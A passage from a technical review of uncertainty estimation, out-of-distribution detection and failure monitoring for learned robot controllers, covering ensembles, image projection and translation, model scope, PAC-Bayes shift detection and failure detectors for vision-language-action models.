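In simulation, a drone learned to fly past a cylinder at a target speed of 0.5 metres per second. When it ignored uncertainty, it came close to the target speed but had fast crashes during training. Taking uncertainty into account made the crashes slower, although too high a value of λ also slowed learning. To test whether the uncertainty estimates were useful or just made the drone more cautious overall, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and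 a constant of 100 improved it only by making the drone much worse at its task. The benefit therefore seems to come from being more cautious when the estimated uncertainty is higher.

The results on real robots were more modest. A drone that took uncertainty into account crashed less, especially at high speeds, but took longer to approach its target speed. A radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and drove at a similar speed to a car that ignored uncertainty. The car's result comes from only two complete experiments per version. The real robots used 5 networks instead of the 50 used in simulation because they had to make decisions in real time.

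These robots were uncertain mainly because they still had little data, and more practice in the same place could fix that. Giving a trained robot a kind of observation it has never encountered is a harder test.

### Unfamiliar pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues ran such a test in simulation, with a robot avoiding a pedestrian. The robot received the pedestrian's position, velocity and size instead of an image. The researchers trained five networks that take a history of observations into account, and ran each one 20 times with dropout. This gave 100 collision predictions for each of 11 possible movements, and took 32 milliseconds per step. The robot chose the movement with the lowest value of

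λ_v × variance + λ_c × mean collision probability + λ_g × time to goal,

where the three λ values set the importance of each term. Unlike Kahn and colleagues, they did not penalise speed under uncertainty, because slowing down isn't always safe, for example on a highway.

The robot trained with pedestrians who cooperated in avoiding it. The researchers then disrupted its observations in four ways and compared it with a robot that ignored uncertainty.

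| Observations | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with the robot that ignored uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Random noise added | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Pedestrian's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Pedestrian's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four unfamiliar conditions, and the robot had fewer collisions in three of them. But when observations were missing, uncertainty rose to more than five times its usual level, even though the robot that ignored uncertainty did about as well. This suggests that the predictor's uncertainty also responds to fairly harmless novelty, the fault this view was meant to avoid.

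The paper's opening example of an unfamiliar hazard is an uncooperative pedestrian. When the researchers replaced the cooperative pedestrians with uncooperative ones, uncertainty did not rise significantly, so the method gave no clear warning. They suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, because cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout may have been overconfident. The robot missed a danger if the second explanation is right, but needed no alarm if the first is.

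### Why the networks can agree and be wrong

McAllister and colleagues doubt that better approximations of the posterior would solve this problem, because the posterior would still be based only on familiar inputs. They give the example of a vision system trained on city driving, which may make overconfident predictions on country roads. In the invented example above, all five networks might have predicted about 4 seconds for the cone. The standard deviation would have been small, and the robot would have driven into the cone.

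D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use a thought experiment to show that even perfect Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model can choose between only two rules, g and h, which give different answers for every input. The training data come from g and rule out h, so the model is certain of g everywhere, including far from any data. Its inference is correct, but its uncertainty doesn't show which inputs are familiar.

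Real networks can represent far more than two rules, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. With common designs, the uncertainty still did not reflect where the training data lay. It did in a model that assumes outputs are similar only for nearby inputs, because the training data then provide little information about distant inputs.

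D'Angelo and Henning argue that generalising well trades off against being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. This is a problem for the second view, which needs both. To remain confident under a black ceiling, the networks must all apply what they learned under white ones. Generalising in the same way could also make them all treat a cone as open floor.

Networks can also make the same error because they were trained the same way. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble on points from a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side. Regularisation, which discourages overly complicated solutions, kept the networks from following the oscillations. The networks disagreed little even where their predictions were clearly wrong, and the error showed up in the ensemble's estimate of noise, although the data had almost none. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates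 of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds in safety-critical uses.

### When a world model predicts many steps ahead

UNISafe, Seo and colleagues' safety filter, uses an ensemble to check a world model's predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement still reveals errors when a world model predicts many steps without new images. They used four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and trained five networks to predict each next latent state. They selected the starting states with the lowest and highest disagreement and had the world model predict 50 steps from each. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

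Disagreement was high at first for the unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones, which stayed low throughout. Meanwhile, errors in the predicted positions accumulated for both. The predicted sequences seemed to drift towards situations that were common in training, even when the simulated body ended up somewhere else. Berger and colleagues suspect the VAE-based world model is the cause. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not help.

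The experiment doesn't show how well ensembles recognise unfamiliar starts, because the researchers used disagreement to select those starts. It is also less relevant to a collision predictor that makes a new prediction from each image. When the world model received new observations at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

UNISafe's value function keeps the worst margin along the predicted path, so high disagreement at the first step still counts after it has faded. An error that builds up slowly from a familiar start is a greater risk, because the disagreement may never cross the threshold.

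### How well ensembles do in practice

These objections show that disagreement is not guaranteed, but it may still be common enough to be useful. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles were more uncertain about examples from unfamiliar datasets, and that their uncertainty estimates matched or beat those from dropout. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that when networks were trained on 5,000 images or fewer, Bayesian ones detected unfamiliar images better than ordinary ones. When McAllister and colleagues tested a real robot car, a plain ensemble avoided more crashes than any other method without an image model.

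But ensembles are not always the best choice. Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with one pedestrian and then added more pedestrians or made them walk faster. The robot switched to a cautious planner when a person was close and its uncertainty about which action to take, rather than about whether a collision would occur, was high. With more pedestrians, this prevented 81% of collisions when the robot used dropout and 59% when it used an ensemble of 20 networks. With faster pedestrians, it prevented 56% with dropout and 16% with the ensemble.

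Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how each method responded to such changes. A team deploying a robot can do the same only for unfamiliar conditions it has thought of.

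## Third view: map the unfamiliar image onto familiar ones, then predict

An ensemble can show that its networks' predictions differ on an unfamiliar image, but each network still receives an image unlike any it trained on. McAllister and colleagues change the image instead of the predictor. For example, their vision system, trained in a city, could handle a country road if a second model gave it a picture of a city street with the same layout to steer by.

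They considered two simpler remedies. Engineers could retrain the predictor on images from the new place, but they rarely have such images in advance. The robot could also learn after it arrives, but it might have to crash to learn what leads to a crash there.

### Why one familiar image is not enough

Suppose a self-driving car sees a foreign traffic sign that means "stop", and the most similar familiar sign means "go". If the car replaces the foreign sign with the familiar one, its predictor receives an image of an ordinary sign, and nothing in that image would make its prediction uncertain. The car drives on and probably crashes. Some unfamiliar objects have no familiar counterpart, so any single replacement would be arbitrary.

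McAllister and colleagues therefore replace the unfamiliar image x* with a probability distribution p(x|x*) over familiar images x that might correspond to it, a step called projection. If half of the sampled images show a "stop" sign and half show a "go" sign, the predictions conflict, and a cautious planner slows the robot down. Under a black ceiling, the sampled images may differ in floor colour but show the walls in the same places. The predictions are then nearly the same, and the robot drives on.

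### Deriving the distribution

Nobody can learn p(x|x*) directly from examples, because x* is not available during training. McAllister and colleagues derive it from a model in which both kinds of image come from the same latent variables z, such as the position of the road and the locations of obstacles. The derivation has three lines:

p(x|x*) = ∫ p(x, z|x*) dz

= ∫ p(x|z, x*) p(z|x*) dz

= ∫ p(x|z) p(z|x*) dz.

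The first line introduces z and integrates over all its values. The second splits the joint probability into two factors. Both steps follow from the rules of probability, so they hold for any model.

The third line relies on the assumption that x* gives no further information about x once z is known. For example, if z records the shape of a corridor and everything standing in it, the colour of the ceiling in x* does not help predict the matching familiar image. The assumption fails if x* contains something important that z leaves out.

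The factor p(x|z) is the decoder of a VAE trained on familiar images. The other factor, p(z|x*), requires an encoder for unfamiliar images, which nobody can train in advance. The second assumption is therefore that an encoder trained only on familiar images can also infer z from unfamiliar ones, which McAllister and colleagues write as p(z|x*) = p(z|x). This is plausible if familiar and unfamiliar scenes vary in the same ways, but it may fail for a new kind of obstacle.

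They do not assume that one decoder serves both kinds of image. If p(x*|z) equalled p(x|z), the same latent variables would produce the same images in both places, so x and x* would have identical distributions and x* would not be out-of-distribution.

The VAE's training helps explain why the ceiling might turn white again. Training penalizes the encoder for the information it puts into z, so the encoder tends to leave out features that hardly varied in the training images. If every training ceiling was white, it probably leaves out ceiling colour. The decoder fills in missing features with what was usual in training, so it produces a white ceiling.

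### From familiar images to a prediction

The second view averages the predictions of many possible sets of network weights w. Projection adds two more integrals, one over the latent variables and one over the familiar images:

p(y|x*, A) = ∫∫∫ p(y|x, A, w) p(w|D) p(x|z) p(z|x*) dw dx dz.

As before, y is the outcome, A is the planned sequence of actions and D is the training data. From right to left, the factors represent encoding the unfamiliar image, decoding it into a familiar one, choosing a set of weights and predicting the outcome. The formula treats the planned actions as familiar because the robot's own controller chooses them.

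Nobody can calculate this integral exactly either, so the robot approximates it by sampling:

p(y|x*, A) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y|x_s, A, w_s),

where S is the number of samples, x_s is a decoded image and w_s is a set of weights. McAllister and colleagues used 100 samples.

The spread of the sampled predictions has two sources. Let T be the predicted time to collision for one image and one set of weights. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, gives

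Var(T) = E[Var(T|x)] + Var(E[T|x]).

The first term comes from the weights and is the variance between the networks' predictions for the same familiar image, averaged over the images. The second comes from the projection and is the variance across images of the networks' average prediction.

Suppose the robot samples two images for a traffic cone, one of open floor and one of a box. In this invented example, two networks predict 5.2 and 4.8 seconds for the floor, and 1.7 and 1.3 seconds for the box. The networks nearly agree about each image, so the first term is only 0.04. Their average predictions are 5.0 seconds for the floor and 1.5 seconds for the box, so the second term is 3.06. Nearly all of the total variance of 3.10 comes from uncertainty about which image the cone corresponds to.

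The projection can therefore reveal a danger even when the networks agree. It can also produce a spread of predictions from a single ordinary network, for which the first term is zero. McAllister and colleagues tested that combination too.

But the second term won't necessarily be large for a strange object. The encoder was trained only on familiar images, and McAllister and colleagues warn that it may behave unpredictably on others. As a possible remedy, they suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that could find suitable values of z without the encoder.

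### What the robot does with each image

While driving, the robot carries out these steps:

1. Encode the camera image x* to get a probability distribution over z.
2. Draw a value of z from that distribution.
3. Decode it into a familiar-looking image x.
4. Draw a set of weights, which for an ensemble means choosing one of its networks, and predict the time to collision from x and the planned actions.
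5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 100 predictions.
6. Calculate their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and ask for help if μ − βσ is below 2 seconds.

The robot treats every image this way, so it never has to decide whether an image is unfamiliar. A familiar image should decode into close copies of itself. The robot doesn't use the planned actions until step 4, so it could reuse the same decoded images to compare several plans.

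Both networks are small. The encoder has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, which scan the image for local patterns, and the decoder mirrors it. The predictor passes the decoded image through four more convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units. A series of LSTM layers, which are designed for sequences, then combines the result with the planned actions. Two layers of 16 units follow before the output.

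### A worked example

The following invented example uses four samples instead of 100 and sets β to 1. In one scene, somebody has repainted a wall that the robot will reach in about 5 seconds. In the other, a new kind of obstacle stands on the planned path.

| Scene | Predicted times to collision (seconds) | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
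| Repainted wall | 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.07 | 4.93 | Drive on |
| New obstacle | 1.5, 5.0, 5.5, 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 1.73 | Stop and ask for help |

The decoded images may show the wall in several familiar colours, but its distance stays the same, so the predictions barely differ. Two of the decoded images of the obstacle seem to show something close by, and the other two show a clear path. The mean of 3.5 seconds would not trigger an intervention by itself, but the standard deviation brings the result below 2 seconds.

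A novelty score would flag both scenes, and might be higher for the wall, because the new paint changes more pixels. For this reason, McAllister and colleagues decided against measuring uncertainty by the difference between x* and its reconstructions.

The choice of β matters more when few of the samples show the danger. Suppose one decoded image in ten shows an obstacle and gives 1.5 seconds, and the other nine give 5 seconds. The mean is 4.65 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.05. With β at 1, the result is 3.6 seconds and the robot drives on. It would stop only if β were above about 2.5.

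### Translating real images into simulated ones

Other roboticists also alter camera images before a learned model receives them. Many of them train a policy, a model that chooses the robot's actions, in simulation and then want to use it in the real world. The policy has never received a real image, so they translate each real image into the simulator's style.

Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2018), in *VR-Goggles for Robots*, trained one network to turn real images into simulated ones and another to do the reverse. Translating an image in one direction and back should return the original, and training penalises any difference. Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the translation, so the researchers added a second penalty to keep consecutive frames consistent. It applies when shifting the input by a few pixels does not shift the output by the same amount.

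They tested the method on a wheeled robot that had learned in simulation to drive towards chairs. In a real office, the robot never succeeded without translation, succeeded in 60% of runs with translation alone, and succeeded in every run with the added penalty.

A driving policy trained in a simulator in three kinds of weather was tested in heavy rain. On routes with other traffic, the full method raised its success rate from 0% to 56%, compared with 75% in the training weather. The average distance between collisions with stationary objects rose from 0.16 to 1.26 kilometres.

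These are large improvements, but the translator typically needs about 2,000 images from each new environment before the robot can work there. It can prepare a robot for a building that someone has already photographed, but not for unexpected conditions. The projection method needs no images from the new environment in advance, but it depends on the encoder processing unfamiliar images well.

In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) trained a translator without any real images. They rendered each simulated scene twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a plain standard style, and trained a network to turn the first version into the second. They hoped the network would handle a real image as one more variation. This resembles the single-encoder assumption of McAllister and colleagues, but the translator was trained on thousands of textures instead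 of the few found in one building.

A robot arm then had to pick up objects it had not seen in training. It succeeded in 70% of attempts with the translator and in 33% to 37% when its policy was trained directly on the random textures. The translator also added false details to the images. The arm often couldn't distinguish a small object in its gripper from something the translator had added there, so it rarely tried again after a failed grasp.

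The policy received both the original image and its translation. After practising on 5,000 real grasps, it resumed retrying failed grasps, and its success rate rose to 91%. James and colleagues think the original image contributed to the improvement, because the policy could learn which image to use for each part of the scene.

*Back to the Source* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also keeps the original image, but for a classifier instead of a robot. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into images step by step. The method adds noise to a corrupted photograph and the diffusion model then removes it, which should produce something closer to the training images. Too much noise erases the object, while too little leaves the corruption. To limit this problem, each denoising step pulls the result towards the coarse structure of the original.

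The classifier then processes both versions, and the method averages the two confidence scores for each class. On severely corrupted photographs, this raised a standard classifier's accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%. An earlier diffusion method, designed to defend against deliberate attacks, did not use the original image's structure or average the two results. It lowered the accuracy of all five classifiers tested, so moving an image closer to the training data can make predictions worse.

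### Editing parts of the image

Some methods alter only certain objects. *ROSO* (Miyashita, Gahtidis and colleagues, 2023) repaints an unfamiliar object as a familiar one. For example, if a simulated robot arm has never trained on a toy lion, the system paints a rhino over the lion and changes the instruction to match. McAllister and colleagues warn against using a single best guess like this, but it carries less risk here because the system keeps the object's outline and measured depth, so the arm still reaches for the right place even if the label is wrong. Turning every unfamiliar object into the same familiar one worked particularly well.

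The repainting reduced packing failures from 29 in 100 runs to 16 when the objects were unfamiliar, and from 91 to 39 when the background colour was unfamiliar. But Miyashita and colleagues applied it only to runs that had already failed, so the tests could not show whether it would have made any successful runs fail. Some repainted blocks also ended up the same colour as another object in the scene, which confused the policy.

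*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, a system that removes distractions from the image instead. A vision-language-action model turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements, and an irrelevant object on the table can make it fail. BYOVLA first uses a general-purpose AI model to identify which objects and backgrounds are irrelevant to the task. It then blurs each irrelevant object in turn and measures how much the robot's planned movements change. If the average change is at least 2 millimetres, it erases the object from the image and fills the gap with plausible background. For an irrelevant background region, it adds noise instead of blur, uses a threshold of 1 millimetre, and changes the region's colour until the planned movements become stable.

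With one robot policy, BYOVLA restored the success rate to 67%, the same as without distracting objects. Erasing every irrelevant object, including those that had little effect on the robot's movements, did not restore it to that level. Hancock and colleagues suggest this is because the training scenes contained clutter, so a tidy scene with traces of editing was unfamiliar too. With another policy, distractions cut the success rate from 100% to 60%, and BYOVLA recovered only part of the loss. The AI model often left some irrelevant objects out of its list, such as the lids on the stove.

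BYOVLA's sensitivity test resembles the idea behind projection, because both check whether a visual change affects the robot's output. When the output varies a lot, McAllister and colleagues make the robot more cautious, while BYOVLA edits the image until the variation goes away. Editing is reasonable if the object is irrelevant, but BYOVLA normally decides this once, at the start of the task, and a person or another robot may move into the scene later. The editing also took about 2 seconds, which is too slow to repeat for every frame on a moving vehicle.

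*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives important objects more protection. Given the instruction "put spoon on towel", it marks the spoon, the towel and the robot as protected and erases listed distractors such as forks and knives. With 18 similar-looking distractors, this raised a policy's success rate in simulation from 43% to 77.5%. In a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, the policy consistently did worse with the edited images than with the originals, perhaps because moderate clutter made the scene more like the policy's training data.

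*DIVA* (2026) weakens irrelevant regions instead of erasing them, in both the image and the policy's internal representation. It also updates its estimate of what is relevant during the task, which BYOVLA normally doesn't do. In its examples with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, the cups the robot had to stack stayed prominent.

### Replacing the camera with predictions

*Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents the Dream Diffusion Policy, a system that stops using the camera image altogether when that image differs too much from the expected one. Its encoder turns three-dimensional camera data and the position of the robot's arm into a latent state. A policy chooses actions from this state, and a world model predicts the states that will follow.

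The system compares each new state with the prediction:

D = ‖O_real − O_pred‖².

If D exceeds a threshold set for each task, the policy switches to the predicted states. The world model then predicts each new state from its own previous prediction and the latest actions, without using the camera.

A separate tracking system handles cases where someone has just moved the object that the robot needs. It measures how far the object has moved and shifts the arm by the same distance, so that their relative position again matches the world model's predictions. The policy can then use predictions to carry out the next movements. If the destination has not moved, the arm later shifts back by the same distance.

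Hu and colleagues tested a real robot arm on pressing a button, pouring tea and stacking blocks, with ten trials of each. When they moved the objects outside the training area partway through a trial, the arm succeeded 83% of the time. A policy with the same tracking but no world model succeeded 3% of the time. In simulation, the success rates were 74% and 24%, but the researchers programmed the timing and size of each shift in advance. The simulated tests therefore measure how well the policy works from predictions, not how well the system detects or tracks a disturbance.

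The predictions seem to become less reliable in more complicated tasks. When every object was within the training area and the arm worked from predictions after its first observations, it succeeded in all the button trials, 80% of the tea trials and 50% of the block trials. Berger and colleagues found that predicted states can drift away from the real ones, which might help explain this, although they studied a different kind of world model.

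D is effectively a novelty score. Richter and Roy's car slows down when its novelty score is high, but the Dream Diffusion Policy responds to a large D by ignoring the camera and continuing from its predictions. In one demonstration, a hand blocked the camera and the arm still finished its task. This is useful if the hand only blocks the view, but the predictions contain no information about a hand that has entered the arm's path.

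*Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) adjusts the robot's planned actions instead of replacing its observations, so that the robot stays in situations similar to those in its demonstrations. This is closer to UNISafe, which also tries to keep the robot in familiar situations.

### Which methods pass on their uncertainty

Every method that changes an observation can change it wrongly. The table shows what each method passes to the decision-making model, and whether that model or the robot's planner receives any indication that the change may be wrong.

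| Method | What the deciding model receives | Uncertainty about the change |
|---|---|---|
| McAllister and colleagues | 100 sampled familiar images | Passed on as the spread of predicted times to collision |
| Zhang and colleagues | One translated image | Not passed on |
| James and colleagues | One translated image and the original | Not measured, but the policy can compare the two |
| Gao and colleagues | One regenerated image and the original | Partly passed on by averaging the classifier's confidence |
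| Miyashita and colleagues | One repainted image and a new instruction | Not passed on |
| Hancock and colleagues | One edited image | Not passed on; sensitivity only determines what to edit |
| Song and colleagues | One edited image | Not passed on |
| Hu and colleagues | One sequence of predicted states | Not passed on; D only determines when to ignore the camera |

Most of the robotics researchers in the table wanted the robot to finish its task more often. A single good guess may be enough for that, since an arm that drops a carrot can usually try again. Detecting a doubtful guess matters more for a car, which can't try again after mistaking a cone for open floor.

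*Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026) translates simulated images into realistic ones for training, and suggests that a model capable of many different outputs is at a disadvantage when the input already determines what the result should show. This reasoning makes sense for a simulated scene, whose contents are fully known. It doesn't apply to a foreign traffic sign, because the car doesn't know which familiar sign it corresponds to.

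Some of the single-guess methods could produce several guesses. Diffusion models start from random noise, so Gao and colleagues could regenerate a photograph many times, and Hu and colleagues could predict many possible futures. The spread of these guesses would be useful only if it grew when the guesses were likely to be wrong. McAllister and colleagues doubt that this holds for the generative adversarial networks common in image translation, which they describe as poorly calibrated.

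Projection also requires a generative model of the training images. That is manageable for a small car trained in one building, but much harder for a robot whose policy builds on data from across the internet. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) questions what "out-of-distribution" means for such a robot. Its list of the main unsolved problems includes identifying the uncertainty that matters to the robot's task.

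## Fourth view: watch for errors and failures instead of novelty

In the fourth view, monitors should check whether a robot's latest output is right and whether its current task is going well. Engineers can ask these questions even if nobody can say what counts as out-of-distribution for a robot trained on data from across the internet. A monitor should flag a wrong prediction in a familiar corridor but not a correct one under an unfamiliar black ceiling. Some monitors check single outputs, such as the label for one image, while others check whole runs, such as an attempt to pick up a mug.

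### Model scope

Guérin and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. Let f be a neural network, x an input from the set X of all possible inputs, and Ω(x) the correct answer for x. The model scope of f is the set of inputs on which f is correct:

D_f = {x in X : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An ideal error monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects all others, whereas an ideal novelty detector accepts every input in D_ID, the set of all in-distribution inputs.

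D_ID depends only on the task and the training data, but D_f also depends on the network. Two networks trained on the same images usually make different mistakes, so they have different scopes and need different monitors, even though the ideal novelty detector would be the same for both.

A novelty detector can reject inputs outside D_ID but inside D_f, which the model answers correctly, and accept inputs inside D_ID but outside D_f, which the model gets wrong. If the unfamiliar images show new classes, only the second mistake is possible. A classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog, so rejecting the frog never discards a correct answer.

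Engineers can measure D_f on any labelled dataset by checking the network's answers. But nobody knows Ω(x) while the robot is running, and a monitor that could always determine whether the network was right would have solved much of the task itself. Model scope is therefore a standard for judging monitors rather than a method of building them, which is how Guérin and colleagues present it. They point out that existing novelty detectors can serve as error monitors without modification, and they want researchers to score these detectors on the errors they catch.

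### What a perfect novelty detector misses

To test how much the choice of standard matters, Guérin and colleagues used three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Using two network designs for each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

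The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. They then measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that the detector rejected, and its precision, the share of its rejections that were errors.

New classes should suit a novelty detector best, but even a perfect detector had a median recall below 0.93 on them, meaning it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of those scenarios. Recall was lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. Precision was necessarily 1 for new classes, but it was considerably lower for the other sets because the network still classified many of those images correctly.

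These recall figures depend heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and every image of a new class. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, a recall of 0.94. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 new ones, it catches 100 of 700 errors, a recall of 0.14. A robot that works mostly in familiar places could easily make most of its errors there.

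Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching the network's errors or on catching unfamiliar images. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the network's internal features for the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It had the highest recall for errors but not for unfamiliar images. A team that chose its monitor using a novelty benchmark could therefore end up with one that catches fewer errors.

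The same reasoning led to a small improvement in how the monitor is trained. Engineers normally fit a monitor to all the training images, including the few that the network misclassifies. One of the networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, but many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes. Fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box without the misclassified images raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68.

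### Judging the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish distribution shift from a model's domain of competence. Distribution shift concerns the data as a whole, as when engineers train a drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly the drone at night. Competence depends on the particular model and input, and a model can lack it even without a shift, because a finite training set contains few examples of rare situations.

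Conversely, the correct prediction can change while the images stay the same. As a drone's motors wear out, its learned model of how it moves can become dangerously inaccurate, and a monitor that checks camera images for novelty will not detect the problem.

Sinha and colleagues want engineers to measure competence by what matters to the whole robot, such as how well the drone lands. A monitor can then use other sensors as well as the model's own input, or check whether different parts of the system agree. For example, a household robot could compare the grasp its policy proposes with one from a conventional grasp planner.

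A drone may tolerate one missed detection but not several in a row, and misses tend to come together because the weather and light that caused one usually last for the whole flight. Sinha and colleagues ask, as an open research question, how many successive misses lead to a failure and how a robot could tell before the failure happens.

### Testing a proven bound

A robot can also judge its surroundings by how well it performs in them. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) score each run from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. A robot arm scores 0 if it lifts the object properly and 1 if it fails. A drone's score rises as it passes closer to an obstacle, so near misses count as well as crashes. They define a new set of environments as out-of-distribution only if the robot's expected score is higher there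 than in training, so strange-looking buildings don't count if the robot does equally well in them.

The robot first needs an upper limit on its cost in familiar environments. Farid and colleagues obtain one from PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). They start with a probability distribution P₀ over possible policies, chosen before they use the training data. Training turns it into a new distribution P, from which they draw the policy that the robot will use. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's expected cost in familiar environments is no more than

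B = C_train + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m).

C_train is the average cost over the m training environments, and D₂ measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. The bound gets tighter with more environments and looser as P moves further from P₀. Training minimises the whole expression.

The robot then completes n runs in the new place, at an average cost of C_new. If C_new is above B, the probability of a result at least that bad in environments no harder than the training ones is at most

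exp(−2n(C_new − B)²),

as long as the bound itself holds. The robot raises an alarm when this number falls to 0.05 or less. Farid and colleagues also built a version that limits both false alarms and missed changes. Either version can answer "unknown" when the evidence is too weak.

They trained a simulated arm on 500 mugs, which gave a bound of 0.1 on its failure rate, and then gave it bowls. The detectors recognised the change after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. Under the formula, a smaller rise in failures takes longer to detect. With this bound, two runs are enough if every grasp fails, but the robot needs 10 if half of them fail and 150 if one in five fails.

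In the drone tests, this delay reduced needless alarms. In one simulated test, every environment contained four randomly placed obstacles, which differed from training but left the drone's expected cost almost unchanged. Two common novelty detectors, which use the confidence of the network's output, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, while the detectors based on cost flagged 0.1%.

The researchers then flew a real drone in wind from a fan, at speeds of up to about 5 metres per second. The drone's policy received only depth images, which don't show wind, but the drone performed worse and the detectors raised an alarm at the highest wind speed. When the researchers instead placed obstacles closer together, the evidence was still too weak for an alarm after ten flights.

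The robot has to perform badly several times before the method detects a problem. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest using predicted costs in future. Their method can detect that a robot does worse in a new building, but it can't warn of a cone 3 seconds ahead.

### Detecting failure from a policy's internal features

Detectors for robot arms are meant to recognise a failure within a single run. Gu and colleagues designed SAFE for vision-language-action models. They report that these models succeed at up to 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones. Because success and failure are both common on new tasks, knowing that a task is new does little to predict how a particular run will end.

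SAFE uses the policy's internal features, the numbers that its last layer computes before they are converted into movements. When Gu and colleagues plotted these features for one policy, those from failing runs of different tasks clustered in the same region. In one run, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot. SAFE trains a small network to turn the features into a failure score, using runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. One version of SAFE scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, while the other uses an LSTM to process the sequence.

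In four simulated tests, the better version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks. The best alternative, which measured how close the current features were to those from earlier successes and failures, averaged 0.74. RND and logpZO, the scores that had done well in FAIL-Detect, averaged 0.66 and 0.71. In two of the four tests, methods that compare several possible actions or successive plans did slightly better than SAFE on unseen tasks, but they need extra computation. On familiar tasks, SAFE's lead over the best alternative was only about 0.01.

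*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in how SAFE learns. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training treats every moment of the run as a failure, including the good grasp. The paper's detector, Hide-and-Seek, also learns from one label per run, but it tries to locate the failure within the run. Training pushes the highest failure score in each failed run above the highest in a successful one. It also finds the point where the score rises fastest, treats this as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

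The table shows balanced accuracy on unseen tasks. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models. The novelty column gives the best of five scores in each test, and the SAFE column gives the result for the better version of SAFE.

| Policy and test | Best novelty score | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| π0, simulation | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
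| π0.5, simulation | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| π0.5, real arm moving cubes | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, real arm with kitchen objects | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Hide-and-Seek's lead over the best novelty score is large in three of the five tests and still clear with kitchen objects. The exception is π0.5 in simulation, where the five novelty scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.70 across familiar and unseen tasks. On familiar tasks, the best novelty score was 0.64, compared with 0.79 for SAFE and 0.86 for Hide-and-Seek. On unseen tasks, the best novelty score beat SAFE and differed from Hide-and-Seek by 0.01, much less than the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

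Park and colleagues also used both failed and successful runs to compute the novelty scores in this comparison, measuring how much closer the current features were to the failures than to the successes. Gu and colleagues did the same in their tests. Both comparisons therefore show that some ways of learning from failures are better than others, but not how well a detector trained only on successful runs would have done. The tests on real robot arms were also small, with 40 runs on unseen tasks in each group.

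Park and colleagues also tried a general-purpose vision-language model as a monitor, asking it at each step whether the robot was failing. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.71 over familiar and unseen tasks, compared with 0.84 for Hide-and-Seek. It took 2.3 seconds per step, while Hide-and-Seek took 0.001.

### Acting on a world model's errors

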